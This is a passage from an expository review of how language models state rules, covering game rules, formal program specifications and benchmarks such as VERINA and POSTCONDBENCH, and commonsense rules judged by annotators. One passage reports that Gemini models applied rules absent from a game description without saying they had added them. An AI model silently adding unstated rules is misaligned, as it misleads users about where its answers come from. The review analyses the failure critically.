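This danger depends on the game. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four. Any of them that mattered much to a good player also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal it. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 positions that can occur found no error that could affect play in a program that had passed the random test.

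Better test cases can expose faults that random ones miss. In another, purpose-built game, a faulty hand-written program lost every time it played, but testing it on 2,000 random games did not reveal the fault. Replacing one of those games with one by a competent player did.

### When examples don't teach the rule

Even when the test exposes a missing rule, a language model may not work it out from the failed cases. Aguilar Martín collected 54 real examples of the rule about pieces and gave GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 up to 12 rounds of correction, but neither wrote the rule. In a further test, with 40, 120 or 200 random games to start from and new ones in every round, both models failed in all 20 attempts at each size. When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a correct program at the first attempt.

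Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules rather than infer them. That seems too strong as a general claim, because when Batzoglou's prompt asked for a missing exception, models found a condition that fitted the examples in most problems. Aguilar Martín's prompt presented an incomplete text as the rules of the game, and the models may have followed it over the examples. Someone who suspects that a rule is missing should probably tell the model.

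### Rules that nobody wrote

Models can also add rules that the prompt doesn't contain. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) gave models complete game descriptions in a formal language and had them work out what happens next. In a game called "farmers", common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind they were holding, but the description contains no such rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied them anyway, without mentioning that they had added them. When asked whether the description contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that these rules were missing.

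The added rules may well be what the game's designer intended. But they are errors when judged against the supplied description, and a user who reads only the model's answer can't tell which rules came from that description. Świechowski and colleagues found similar additions elsewhere. In one game that allows movement in only four directions, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves.

Familiar words seem to encourage such mistakes when their usual meanings don't fit the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the exact position after five moves in 73% of cases when the description used meaningful names. The share fell to 64% when random strings replaced the names, and to 52% with unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest". The rules were logically identical each time, so the ordinary meanings of the unrelated words probably interfered with how the model applied them.

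Even without any invented rules, models were worse at listing the possible moves than at predicting what a given move would do. Across 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact next position 96% of the time but the exact list of legal moves only 84% of the time. In chess the figures were 85% and 15%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one missing or extra move makes the whole list count as wrong. But a planner needs an exact list, since including an illegal move can make a plan fail and omitting a legal one can rule out the only plan that works.

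A model given no written rules has to rely on examples and its own knowledge. When Aguilar Martín asked the model about Trike, an abstract board game, it replied that it didn't reliably know the rules. When the prompt contained only sample games of Trike and asked for a program, the model wrote one with definite rules every time, and all five programs failed the test on those games. A direct question revealed the model's uncertainty about Trike and the missing rules in "farmers", but a request for finished work revealed neither. Asking a model what it is unsure of before it writes the rules is therefore an easy precaution, though two games are little evidence that it would work elsewhere.

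## What programs require and guarantee

Most programs do a single job, such as sorting a list, and programmers can state what the program needs and what it delivers separately from the code. The precondition states which inputs the program must handle, much as an action's precondition states when a robot can act. The postcondition states what must be true of the output. Together they form a specification, which is an exception-free rule. For every input x that meets the precondition P, the output f(x) meets the postcondition Q:

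$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, f(x))\bigr)$$

Researchers can measure mistakes in these rules more exactly than in any other kind of stated rule. The model writes each rule in a formal language, so nobody has to translate it from English. A computer can compare the rule with a reference on thousands of inputs, and sometimes a proof covers every possible input.

### A special case at zero

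Suppose a function called digits returns the digits of a whole number n as a list, so digits(407) is [4, 0, 7]. Its precondition is that n isn't negative. Its postcondition could be that the list isn't empty, every entry is between 0 and 9, and the entries spell n. But [0, 7] also spells 7, so the author adds that the first entry is never 0, forgetting that the right answer for 0 is [0].

| What the postcondition adds | [0] for 0 | [0, 0] for 0 | [0, 7] for 7 | Verdict |
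|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Too weak |
| The first entry is never 0 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Too strong |
| The first entry isn't 0 unless n is 0 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Too weak |
| The first entry isn't 0 unless it is the only one | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Correct |

No program can satisfy the second version when n is 0, because every list that spells 0 starts with 0. The author could also repair this version by changing the precondition to "n is at least 1". The rule would then be true but too narrow, because it would no longer cover 0.

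A missing condition strengthens the rule if it belongs in the precondition and weakens it if it belongs in the postcondition. If the precondition allows negative numbers, the rule covers more inputs, and it is false if the function crashes on −7. If the postcondition requires only that every entry be a digit, the rule stays true but no longer excludes faulty programs. This matters because people use postconditions to decide whether an output is right, and [0, 7] meets this one but is wrong.

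In VERINA, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had to specify a program that adds two numbers, each stored as a list of digits in reverse order. Its postcondition required the correct sum but didn't rule out leading zeros, so it accepted [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, as well as [2, 1].

### Requirements that go missing

Ye and colleagues gave ten models descriptions of 189 small programs and asked for specifications in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 52.3% of its specifications correct in both halves. The table shows how three of the stronger models went wrong. A condition counts as undecided if the evaluator couldn't tell whether it was too weak or couldn't tell whether it was too strong, so the undecided column gives a range.

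| Model | Condition | Doesn't compile | Too weak | Too strong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Precondition | 6.2% | 9.6% | 1.6% | 2–4% |
| o3 | Postcondition | 23.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 15–18% |
| o4-mini | Precondition | 5.4% | 10.7% | 0.6% | 2–3% |
| o4-mini | Postcondition | 22.7% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 16–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Precondition | 4.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 5–7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Postcondition | 27.3% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 15–21% |

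All ten models wrote more preconditions that were too weak than too strong. Some programs, such as one that removes every copy of a number from a list, accept any input, so no precondition for them can be too weak. Among programs that do restrict their input, the share of preconditions that are too weak must therefore be higher than the table shows. For postconditions, the undecided cases far outnumber the known mistakes, so the table can't show whether they are more often too weak or too strong.

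In one case, o4-mini's entire precondition was "True", which allows every input. The program takes each number in one list, finds it in a second list, and returns the first larger number after it. The description stated that neither list contains duplicates and that the second list contains every number in the first. Without these requirements, the right answer can be unclear. For example, if the second list is 1, 2, 1, 3, the answer for 1 could be 2 or 3.

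The prompt may explain some of these omissions. It included the instruction that the precondition "should be as permissive as possible", and a model that follows this literally could drop any requirement the code might not need.

Xie and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 on *VeriContest*, their 1,006 problems from programming contests. Each model had one attempt to turn a problem's description into a specification for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. These are the results for the two best models:

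| Result | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves correct | 57% | 27% |
| Syntax error | 31% | 35% |
| Only the precondition wrong | 8% | 10% |
| Only the postcondition wrong | 3% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 7% |

When the same two models wrote ordinary code for these problems, it passed all the tests 98% and 95% of the time. Much of the difference between code and specifications comes from unfamiliar notation. Among specifications without syntax errors, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's were correct. GPT-5.5 had more trouble with preconditions, and Claude Opus 4.7 with postconditions.

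Some of the wrong preconditions may be harmless. The reference for one problem requires a list of at most 100,000 numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion. A model that omits such a limit fails the comparison, even if the program would work without it.

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, avoided unfamiliar notation by asking for preconditions and postconditions as ordinary Python functions that return true or false. They gave 24 models a description of each of 40 programs, with a few example inputs and outputs but no code, and repeated each request ten times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an average of 78% of its answers correct, counting preconditions and postconditions together.

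The models generally did better on preconditions than on postconditions, probably because the preconditions were simpler. Of the 19 preconditions, 10 needed no statement about every item in a list, compared with 5 of the 40 postconditions. The other 21 programs accept any input, and the experimenters didn't ask for preconditions for them, so the results don't show how often a model would invent a requirement that a program doesn't have.

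### Guarantees that are true but say too little

Programs from real software projects are harder to specify than contest problems, because they often depend on other code in the project. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) collected 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects and asked five models to write only postconditions, based on the code, the programmers' comments, or both.

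They called a set of postconditions correct if it held whenever the original function ran in the project's own tests. To test completeness, they made small changes to each function that caused it to fail its tests, such as replacing a returned value with nothing. This produced an average of about 24 faulty versions per function, and a correct set was complete if it rejected all of them.

| Model | Correct | Correct and complete | Complete share of correct sets |
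|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more correct sets than GPT-5 but fewer complete ones. A weaker postcondition is more likely to be true, but also more likely to let a faulty program through. With five attempts instead of one, GPT-5's chance of writing at least one correct set rose to 80%, but its chance of writing a complete one rose only to 45%.

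The standard for completeness is strict, because letting even one faulty version through is enough to fail. The tested models also didn't see the faulty versions, while the model that drafted the reference postconditions did. But the result doesn't depend on a few unusual faults. When Zhang and Zhai used a random 80% of the faulty versions, GPT-5's score rose only from 25.5% to 26.2%.

They also examined 50 faulty versions that correct postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to catch. In 78% of these cases, the postconditions didn't constrain the returned value enough. For example, they might check its type or rough size, but not whether it was the right result for the input. In another 16%, they didn't cover a change that the function makes to stored data.

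Complete postconditions were much harder to write for longer functions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from code alone, it wrote them for 39% of functions with fewer than 20 lines, but for only 8% of those with 40 or more.

A proof doesn't help if the postcondition is too weak. In another test by Xie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a specification, a program and a proof for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. The program was correct and Verus accepted the proof, but the postcondition guaranteed only that the answer contains two entries. A program that always returned [5, 5] would also satisfy it. The precondition also didn't require the list to be sorted.

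Models can also miss a condition that the description states. In one task by Prasetya and colleagues, a program must return the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as the same *letter* two or more times in a row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but counted "11" as a stutter. None of the 24 models got this postcondition right in ten attempts. Prasetya and colleagues acknowledge that a human programmer might also miss the word "letter".

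Some of these scores would have been higher with weaker tests. Prasetya and colleagues first wrote tests by hand that covered every branch of each program, then used software to generate several times as many. The new tests exposed mistakes in 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet postconditions that had passed all the handwritten tests.

### What feedback repaired

Faria, Trigo and colleagues got a much better result in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (January 2026). They took 110 short programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and removed the specifications and everything else the verifier needs for a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to write the missing parts from the code, a comment describing its purpose, and tests. If the verifier rejected an attempt, the models received its error messages and tried again. 108 programs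 passed within eight attempts.

Faria and colleagues then compared by hand the preconditions and postconditions of all 110 programs with expert-written ones. For the two unsolved programs, they used Claude Opus 4.5's first attempt. In 106 cases the specifications were logically equivalent, though only 12 had the same wording. Three of the other four had a precondition that was too weak, and the fourth had a postcondition that was too strong.

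A comparison with independent attempts shows that much of the high success rate comes from feedback. Each figure is the share of programs for which everything passed the verifier.

| Method | First attempt | Within five attempts | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 50.9% | 57.3% | Not tested |
| Repairs using error messages | 47.3% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

But these figures overstate how much feedback improved the specifications themselves. To pass, the models also had to write loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats, and intermediate steps that help the verifier complete a proof. More than half of the programs needed such steps, and programs that needed many were especially hard to solve.

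Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude Opus 4.5's failed attempts, leaving out syntax errors and attempts that ran out of time. Only 7 had code that passed but tests that failed because of a weak or missing postcondition, so most of the feedback probably served to repair proofs. The experimenters didn't compare the models' first drafts with the expert specifications, so we can't tell how many of the 106 were right from the start.

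The tests are good at finding weak postconditions because Dafny checks them by trying to prove the expected result from the specification alone, without running the program. If the expected result of digits(7) is [7], a postcondition that also allows [0, 7] will fail the test, even if the code always returns [7].

Neither the tests nor the verifier will catch a weak precondition if the code can handle the extra inputs. The tests use valid inputs, which a weaker precondition also allows, and the verifier can still prove that the code works. This probably explains why most of the remaining errors were weak preconditions. For example, one description requires a non-empty list. The model left out this requirement, but the code handles an empty list safely.

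These errors disappeared when the experimenters added tests that should fail, such as a binary search of an unsorted list. If the verifier accepted such a test, they told the model. Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four specifications.

Feedback from a verifier doesn't seem to be enough for people to write specifications reliably. Faria and colleagues gave seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny a series of tasks, each with a 15-minute limit. The students completed 42% of the tasks on their own and 86% with a tool that uses a language model to write the missing parts. The study was small, and the tasks included proofs as well as specifications.

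### Rules that run as tests

A property-based test is a less formal way to check a rule about a program. One part, the generator, produces random inputs, and the other checks that every output has a given property. For the digits function, the generator could produce whole numbers, and the test could check that each output spells its input. The generator acts as the precondition and the check as the postcondition.

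In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) had models write such tests for 40 Python library functions, using the libraries' documentation. They measured three things, each of which the digits function can illustrate.

| Measure | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The test runs without errors | The generator produces −7 and the function crashes |
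| Soundness | The test checks only properties that must hold | The test requires that the first digit is never 0 |
| Property coverage | The test fails when the function violates a documented property | The test passes although the function returns [0, 7] for 7 |

A later version of the study covers GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. In the best method, GPT-4 listed up to five properties and then wrote a test for each. It needed 2.4 attempts on average to produce a valid and sound test. But it wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties in the documentation, so here too, the model was better at stating true rules than at covering all of them.

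In one example, GPT-4 kept an exception to a rule. The cumsum function in the NumPy library returns the running totals of a list, and the last total should equal the list's sum. According to the documentation, the two may differ for floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for decimals) because of rounding. GPT-4's test left these numbers out of that check.

In another test, GPT-4's generator for lengths of time set no upper limit on the number of days. Python can store lengths of time only up to a maximum, so the generator could produce values that caused an error. The generator amounts to an overly broad rule about which inputs are valid.

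Newer work can prevent this kind of mistake. Xie and colleagues had a language model write input generators for their contest problems, together with proofs that every generated input meets the precondition, and Verus checked the proofs. Such a generator can't produce invalid inputs, but it may still leave out valid ones, such as an empty list. To reduce this risk, Xie and colleagues also asked for generators that target likely mistakes, for example by producing inputs of the smallest and largest size.

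Ye and colleagues used property-based tests, which try random inputs, to check o4-mini's specifications when simpler methods gave no answer. Raising the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 reduced the share of undecided results from 10.5% to 7.2%, but raising it to 2,000 made no further difference.

### Reading a rule and remembering one

In all of these experiments, the prompt included a description or the code, so the model didn't need to remember that the lists contain no duplicates or that a stutter consists of letters. The results therefore mainly measure how well the model extracts such facts from the prompt. To test recall, researchers would have to name a well-known method, such as binary search, and ask when it works, without providing a description or code. Some recall may still have helped, since many of the tasks come from public collections of programming problems.

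Many of the models' failures came from having to recall the notation. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 54% failed because the model had misused the specification language. In Java, for instance, the models often referred to the earlier value of a variable that didn't exist before the function ran. Another 34% failed because they required behaviour that neither the code nor the comments supported. An error rate for specifications in an unusual language is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would leave out a condition in plain English.

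Giving models the code as well as the description made little difference in VERINA. The share of correct specifications went from 51.0% to 50.6% for o4-mini and from 42.6% to 43.9% for GPT-4.1. But a rule based on the code can describe what the program actually does, including its bugs, rather than what it should do. Prasetya and colleagues withheld the code partly for this reason.

The one postcondition that was too strong in Faria and colleagues' comparison shows the difference. According to its comment, the program returns a position where a value occurs in a list. The code searches from the beginning, so it always returns the first such position, and the model's postcondition guaranteed this. The guarantee was true of the code, but a programmer who later switched to a faster search that returns a different position would break it, even though the program would still match the comment.

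## Everyday rules judged by people

No program can check the rule "if a person is old enough to drive a car, that person can drive it", so people have to judge it, and their verdict depends on which exceptions they think of. An annotator who thinks of an 18-year-old without a licence will reject the rule, and one who doesn't will probably accept it.

Most research on the everyday rules that models state relies on people's judgments of those rules. The main studies used models from 2019 to 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated them with models from 2025 or 2026. The studies' percentages are therefore poor estimates for current models, but the rules are still difficult to judge.

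### How GPT-4 wrote rules about daily life

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, built a large collection of everyday rules that GPT-4 recalled from its training. They worked in five steps:

1. They paired up 32 general terms, such as "person", "food" and "vehicle". GPT-4 proposed conclusions that connect each pair, such as "person X can drive vehicle Y". For some types of rule, they also used the opposite conclusion, "X cannot drive Y".
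2. GPT-4 wrote conditions for each conclusion, both in English and in a logical notation.
3. A program removed badly formed rules and rules with more than three conditions. GPT-4 then judged whether each remaining rule was true. About 62% of the rules passed both filters.
4. To add variety, they replaced some conditions and conclusions with others that GPT-4 had linked to them by a further rule.
5. Three crowd workers judged each rule, and a rule stayed in the collection only if all three accepted it.

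The prompts made it hard for GPT-4 to write a rule without exceptions. They banned negative words such as "not" or "never" in the conditions, so GPT-4 couldn't add "and X is not drunk". One of the sample rules was that a person above the minimum age for a vehicle can drive it. The prompt for GPT-4's own check used much the same rule as an example of a true one. Both rules leave out the licence, so the examples given to GPT-4 treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one.

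### What the acceptance rates measure

The share of rules that all three workers accepted varied by type:

| Type of rule | Example of a conclusion | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Food X comes from region Y | 54% |
| Interaction | Tool X can fit in tool Y | 53% |
| Need | Person X needs to water plant Y | 49% |
| Possible use | Person X can drive vehicle Y | 48% |
| Access | Person X can access show Y | 37% |

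These figures are shares of the rules that reached the workers, so they shouldn't be read as GPT-4's accuracy. The filters had already removed many of the bad rules, which raises the figures. But the workers also judged whether a rule was clear, and a single objection was enough to remove it. If each of the three workers independently rejected a fifth of true rules because of awkward wording, only 0.8³, or 51%, would survive. On the other hand, a rule that all three accepted may still have an exception that none of them thought of.

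A smaller test gives a better idea of how well GPT-4 judged its own rules. People checked 100 rules that GPT-4 had not yet filtered and found 42 of them valid. GPT-4 approved 40 of these 42, but also 39 of the 58 invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a rule was valid. Of the rules it approved, 51% were valid, compared with 42% of all 100.

It is also unclear how strictly the workers were supposed to judge the rules. Wang and colleagues say the workers had to decide whether the conclusion follows logically from the conditions. But they used the same form in a later test, which they say asked whether a rule is correct "with high probability". A rule can meet that second standard and still have many exceptions.

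The difference between rules that always hold and rules that usually hold matters when rules are combined. Wang and colleagues made another 6,680 rules by chaining simpler ones and didn't have people verify them, reasoning that correct rules combine into correct rules. That is true of rules without exceptions. But if each rule holds only 90% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the four links in the longest chains all hold at once only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

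In at least one case, GPT-4 lost marks for being stricter than the label. The rule was that if a person's job requires a skill, and cooking a certain food requires the same skill, then the person can cook that food. The label was "true", but GPT-4 answered "false" because cooking also takes knowledge of recipes and techniques. Wang and colleagues call this a "necessary bias", a tendency to consider every condition that the conclusion needs. They use it to explain why GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on rules of this form. But if the rule is meant to have no exceptions, GPT-4's answer was right. Butchers and sushi chefs both need knife skills, and many butchers can't make sushi. A model that gets better at noticing missing conditions could score worse on labels like this one.

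### Rules inferred from a few facts

In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a tiny model by current standards, infer rules from facts in the prompt. For example, from descriptions of the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews, the model should infer that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. Four filters, also language models, then looked for rules that conflicted with the facts, didn't reflect reality, were no more general than the facts, or were trivial, such as incomplete sentences.

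One of the researchers labeled 45% of the unfiltered rules as good. Filters trained on such labels raised the share to 70% but also removed nearly half of the good rules.

Yang and colleagues then examined 100 rules that had passed every filter. Some had faults that the filters should have caught. ("Not general" here means that a rule hardly goes beyond the facts, which is different from being over-narrow.) They also found four other kinds of weak rule:

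| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct but uninformative | If a land is green, it probably contains forests. |
| Correct but unrelated to the facts | If a place is deeper, one may find something strange there. (The facts gave the depth and shape of the Mariana Trench.) |
| Not completely correct | If a wire moves, it might induce a voltage. |
| Meaningless | If an event is good for a person and the family, the effect on the family is greater. |

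The wire rule lacks a condition, because a moving wire induces a voltage only in a magnetic field. Another rule in the group says that an economy based on textiles might have an industrial revolution, and Yang and colleagues accept it only for a certain period of history. But the group also includes the rule that strong-smelling fruit probably tastes good, which adding a single condition wouldn't correct. So even the size of this group wouldn't show how often GPT-J left out a condition.

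The words "might" and "probably" complicate the verdicts further. The wire rule is literally true, since a moving wire does sometimes induce a voltage, and is faulty only for a reader who expects to learn when this happens. The label "correct" for the rule about green land also seems generous, because a lot of green land is pasture.

The labels included a middle grade for rules that reflect reality most of the time. The number of rules with that grade would be close to the number with exceptions, but the main results give only one combined score for realism, which rose from 0.60 to 0.80 with the trained filters. When Yang and colleagues tried the newer model LLaMA, it wrote sounder rules and the filters removed hardly any, which is another reason not to apply the GPT-J figures to current models.

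### Telling a story instead

Models might have learned more about everyday life than their rules suggest, because people usually pass on such knowledge in stories. *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three early chatbots. For each question, such as where adults use glue sticks, a model wrote either relevant rules or a story about a past experience. One of ChatGPT's rules was that glue sticks are commonly used for arts and crafts. Its story was about a woman called Jane who used one in an office to put together a presentation board.

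The researchers judged 50 stories and 50 sets of rules from each model:

| Model | Stories correct | Rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 96% | 90% |
| Vicuna | 94% | 92% |
| Alpaca | 88% | 78% |

Altogether, 139 of 150 stories and 130 of 150 sets of rules were correct, a difference that could be due to chance. In a much larger sample judged by ChatGPT, the stories were also rated correct more often, but by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

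Even a clear lead for stories wouldn't show that the models know more in story form, because a story is easier to get right. Jane's story only has to be possible, so an office without glue sticks doesn't refute it. ChatGPT's rules about glue sticks also allow exceptions, with words such as "commonly", "often" and "may", so the 90% result is weak evidence of how well it would do if asked for rules that always hold.

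A fairer comparison is how much the stories and rules helped the models answer questions. Bian and colleagues conclude that stories help more with daily events and rules help more with science. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. On five tests about daily events, stories helped more than rules in 14 of 15 comparisons across the three models. On seven science tests, rules helped more in only 12 of 21, and half of those were with Vicuna. ChatGPT also did better without either on four of the five tests about daily events.

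One of the other tests, WinoVenti, has questions about exceptions, such as whether a painted walnut is edible or toxic. ChatGPT answered 75% of them correctly on its own, 78% with its stories and 79% with its rules. Recalling general rules first evidently didn't make it overlook more exceptions.

### Supplying the conditions that people leave out

*PaCo*, the collection of everyday conditions, tested directly whether models could supply a missing condition. It took 3,000 statements from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, about what things are for, what causes what and what people want. It then asked crowd workers what makes each one possible and what makes it impossible. Quality checks left 6,600 enabling conditions, which belong in a rule's precondition, and 5,800 disabling ones, which are its exceptions.

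People found this harder for some kinds of statements than for others. Experts rated 93% of the workers' answers as informative for statements about uses, 70% for causes and 61% for desires. Statements about causes and desires also took the workers about 3.5 times as long.

Qasemi and colleagues then gave language models three tasks. The table shows the best result on each, after the models had extra training on part of the collection.

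| Task | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a condition enables or disables a statement (F1) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Choose the right condition from four (accuracy) | 68% | 92% |
| Write a condition (share informative) | 48% | 100% |

The high score on the first task may be misleading, because the models could have learned to rely on cues in the wording. On the third task, the other models scored only 11% to 36%. The models often had the right topic but confused enabling conditions with disabling ones, a mistake that would make a rule exclude the cases it should cover. One chose "Your car is out of fuel" as something that makes it possible for gas to provide energy. Another wrote that washing clothes can't make them fresh if the clothes are dirty.

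All of these models date from 2020 or before, and a current model would very likely do far better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model states complete rules. In the third task, the prompt indicated that a condition was missing, and the model had to supply one. To state a complete rule, a model has to find every condition without such a prompt. *PaCo* can't test for completeness, because the workers gave at most three conditions of each kind for a statement and didn't try to list them all.

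*PINKS* (Qasemi, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) looked for a cheaper source of conditions by searching collections of everyday statements for words such as "unless" and "only if". The search found about 113,000 conditions, of which only a tenth were disabling. One sentence was "Swimming pools have cold water in the winter unless they are heated." Not all of the sentences are true. According to another, a drum makes noise only if you beat it, but a drum also makes noise if it falls down the stairs.

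Extra training on these sentences and variations of them raised a model's score at telling enabling from disabling conditions in *PaCo* from 77.1 to 79.4. The score rose by less than one point on three similar datasets and doubled on a fourth. All of these tests require a model only to recognize a condition, not to think of one.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still miss unstated conditions. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which a place is close enough to walk to, but the purpose of the trip is to have a car washed or repaired. Walking is sensible for most short trips, but these require taking the car. On average, models correctly answered only 40% of the questions with hidden physical constraints like this one. According to *BrainBench*, they know that a car wash requires a car but fail to use that knowledge. The questions test answers about single cases, so they don't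 show how often these models would leave out the exception when stating a general rule.

### What annotators overlook

People also know exceptions that don't come to mind when they need them. Psychologists have studied this with if-then sentences such as "If a person does sports, then the person loses weight." *Specificity effects in reasoning with counterintuitive and arbitrary conditionals* explains that people sometimes refuse to conclude that a particular person who does sports will lose weight, because they know it doesn't always happen. In *Inference suppression and semantic memory retrieval*, De Neys, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle (2003) varied the number of counterexamples from zero to four and found that each additional one made a difference. An annotator's "yes" may therefore mean only that no exception came to mind.

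Asking several people helps most when the exception is easy to think of. Suppose that each annotator independently has a chance d of thinking of it. The chance that all three miss it is

$$(1-d)^3$$

which is 12.5% if d is one half, but 73% if d is one tenth. In practice the annotators aren't independent, because they have mostly seen the same typical cases, so an unusual exception is even more likely to escape all three. The reviewers who accepted 87% of a set of product-sorting rules had the same problem.

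Instructions can also steer annotators away from exceptions. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), a set of everyday questions, tells annotators that the goal is to assess "typical human judgments, not theoretical possibility". That standard suits deciding whether an answer is reasonable, but someone who applied it to rules meant to hold without exception would accept many false ones, because exceptions are usually atypical cases.

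Annotators who think of the same case may still disagree about whether it is an exception. One of Wang and colleagues' rules is that a person who is allergic to a substance cannot eat food that contains it. Plenty of people with a mild allergy do eat such food, which refutes the rule if "cannot" means "is unable to", but not if it means "should not". The same ambiguity affects the case of the 18-year-old without a licence, who may be able to drive but not allowed to.

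Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured disagreement on much simpler questions, such as whether the sentence "He drinks milk" is plausible. They distinguish disagreement that arises because some annotators are stricter overall from disagreement on particular questions. They call the first kind level noise and measure it by the standard deviation of the annotators' average verdicts. For example, if three annotators accept 70%, 80% and 90% of the same rules, the level noise is about 8 percentage points.

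Kejriwal and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in the laboratory and among online workers. The disagreement changed estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. So a gap of a few points between the scores for two models' everyday rules could come from the choice of annotators.

Agreement also depends on the subject. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) scored people and models on how well their judgments of 4,407 statements matched other people's. The scores usually rose most when the paper counted only statements of fact or descriptions of the physical world. Annotators' verdicts are therefore probably more reliable for a rule about what sinks in water than for one about what people want.

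It would be better to ask annotators to describe a case that breaks the rule than to ask them whether the rule is true. They are more likely to find an exception if they search for one, and other people can then check the case, which is much easier than thinking of it. People may still disagree about whether the unlicensed 18-year-old "can" drive, but then the rule's author knows which word to make more precise.

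## Why exceptions drop out: general sentences that tolerate them

People who approve a false everyday rule often know the exception that refutes it. Part of the reason may be that people normally generalize in sentences that allow exceptions. Telling a child that birds fly isn't a mistake, even though penguins can't. Like "metals are solid at room temperature", "birds fly" is a generic, so it can be true despite its exceptions. Language models learn from text that contains many such sentences. If a model turns them into rules that begin with "all" or "whenever", the exceptions will be missing.

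### What makes a generic acceptable

Generics such as "birds fly" aren't equivalent to sentences such as "most birds fly". Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, point out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although over 99% of mosquitoes don't. People also reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

It also matters how well a property sets the kind apart from others. In 2022, Ryu, Yang and Park had people rate generics and fitted a formula to the ratings, which Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use as their standard for human judgment:

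$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

People accept a generic about a very distinctive property however rare the property is, so a generic that everyone accepts may still have a great many exceptions. Acceptability runs from −3 to 3, and so does distinctiveness, which is how strongly the property points to the kind. Prevalence is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. When distinctiveness is 0, raising prevalence from 0 to 100 raises acceptability from −1.81 to 2.19, so people go from rejecting the generic to accepting it. When distinctiveness is 3, the same change raises acceptability only from 1.67 to 2.67.

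Listeners tend to forget that general sentences allow exceptions. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, found that people need little evidence to accept a generic statement but draw very strong conclusions from it. A claim can therefore become stronger as it passes from one person to the next, even if nobody adds the word "all".

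### "All ducks lay eggs"

People sometimes accept a general sentence that has exceptions even when it contains "all". In experiments by Leslie and colleagues, adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, although male ducks don't lay eggs. Psychologists call this generic overgeneralization.

To explain this, Leslie and colleagues propose that generics such as "ducks lay eggs" express the mind's automatic way of generalizing. In their view, checking a claim about "all ducks" takes effort, so people sometimes judge the easier generic instead. This fits earlier research in which three-year-olds answered questions about "all shoes" as if the word "all" weren't there, though they could correctly say whether all the crayons were in a box.

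*A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect* argues that more ordinary explanations are probably enough. People may not know the facts, or may take "all ducks" to mean all species of duck. They may use "all" loosely, or be thinking only of the ducks that could lay eggs. Leslie and colleagues tested some of these explanations and found that the effect persisted. Even people who had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs accepted "all ducks lay eggs" almost 20% of the time. Still, a reminder removed more than half of the errors, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of the males.

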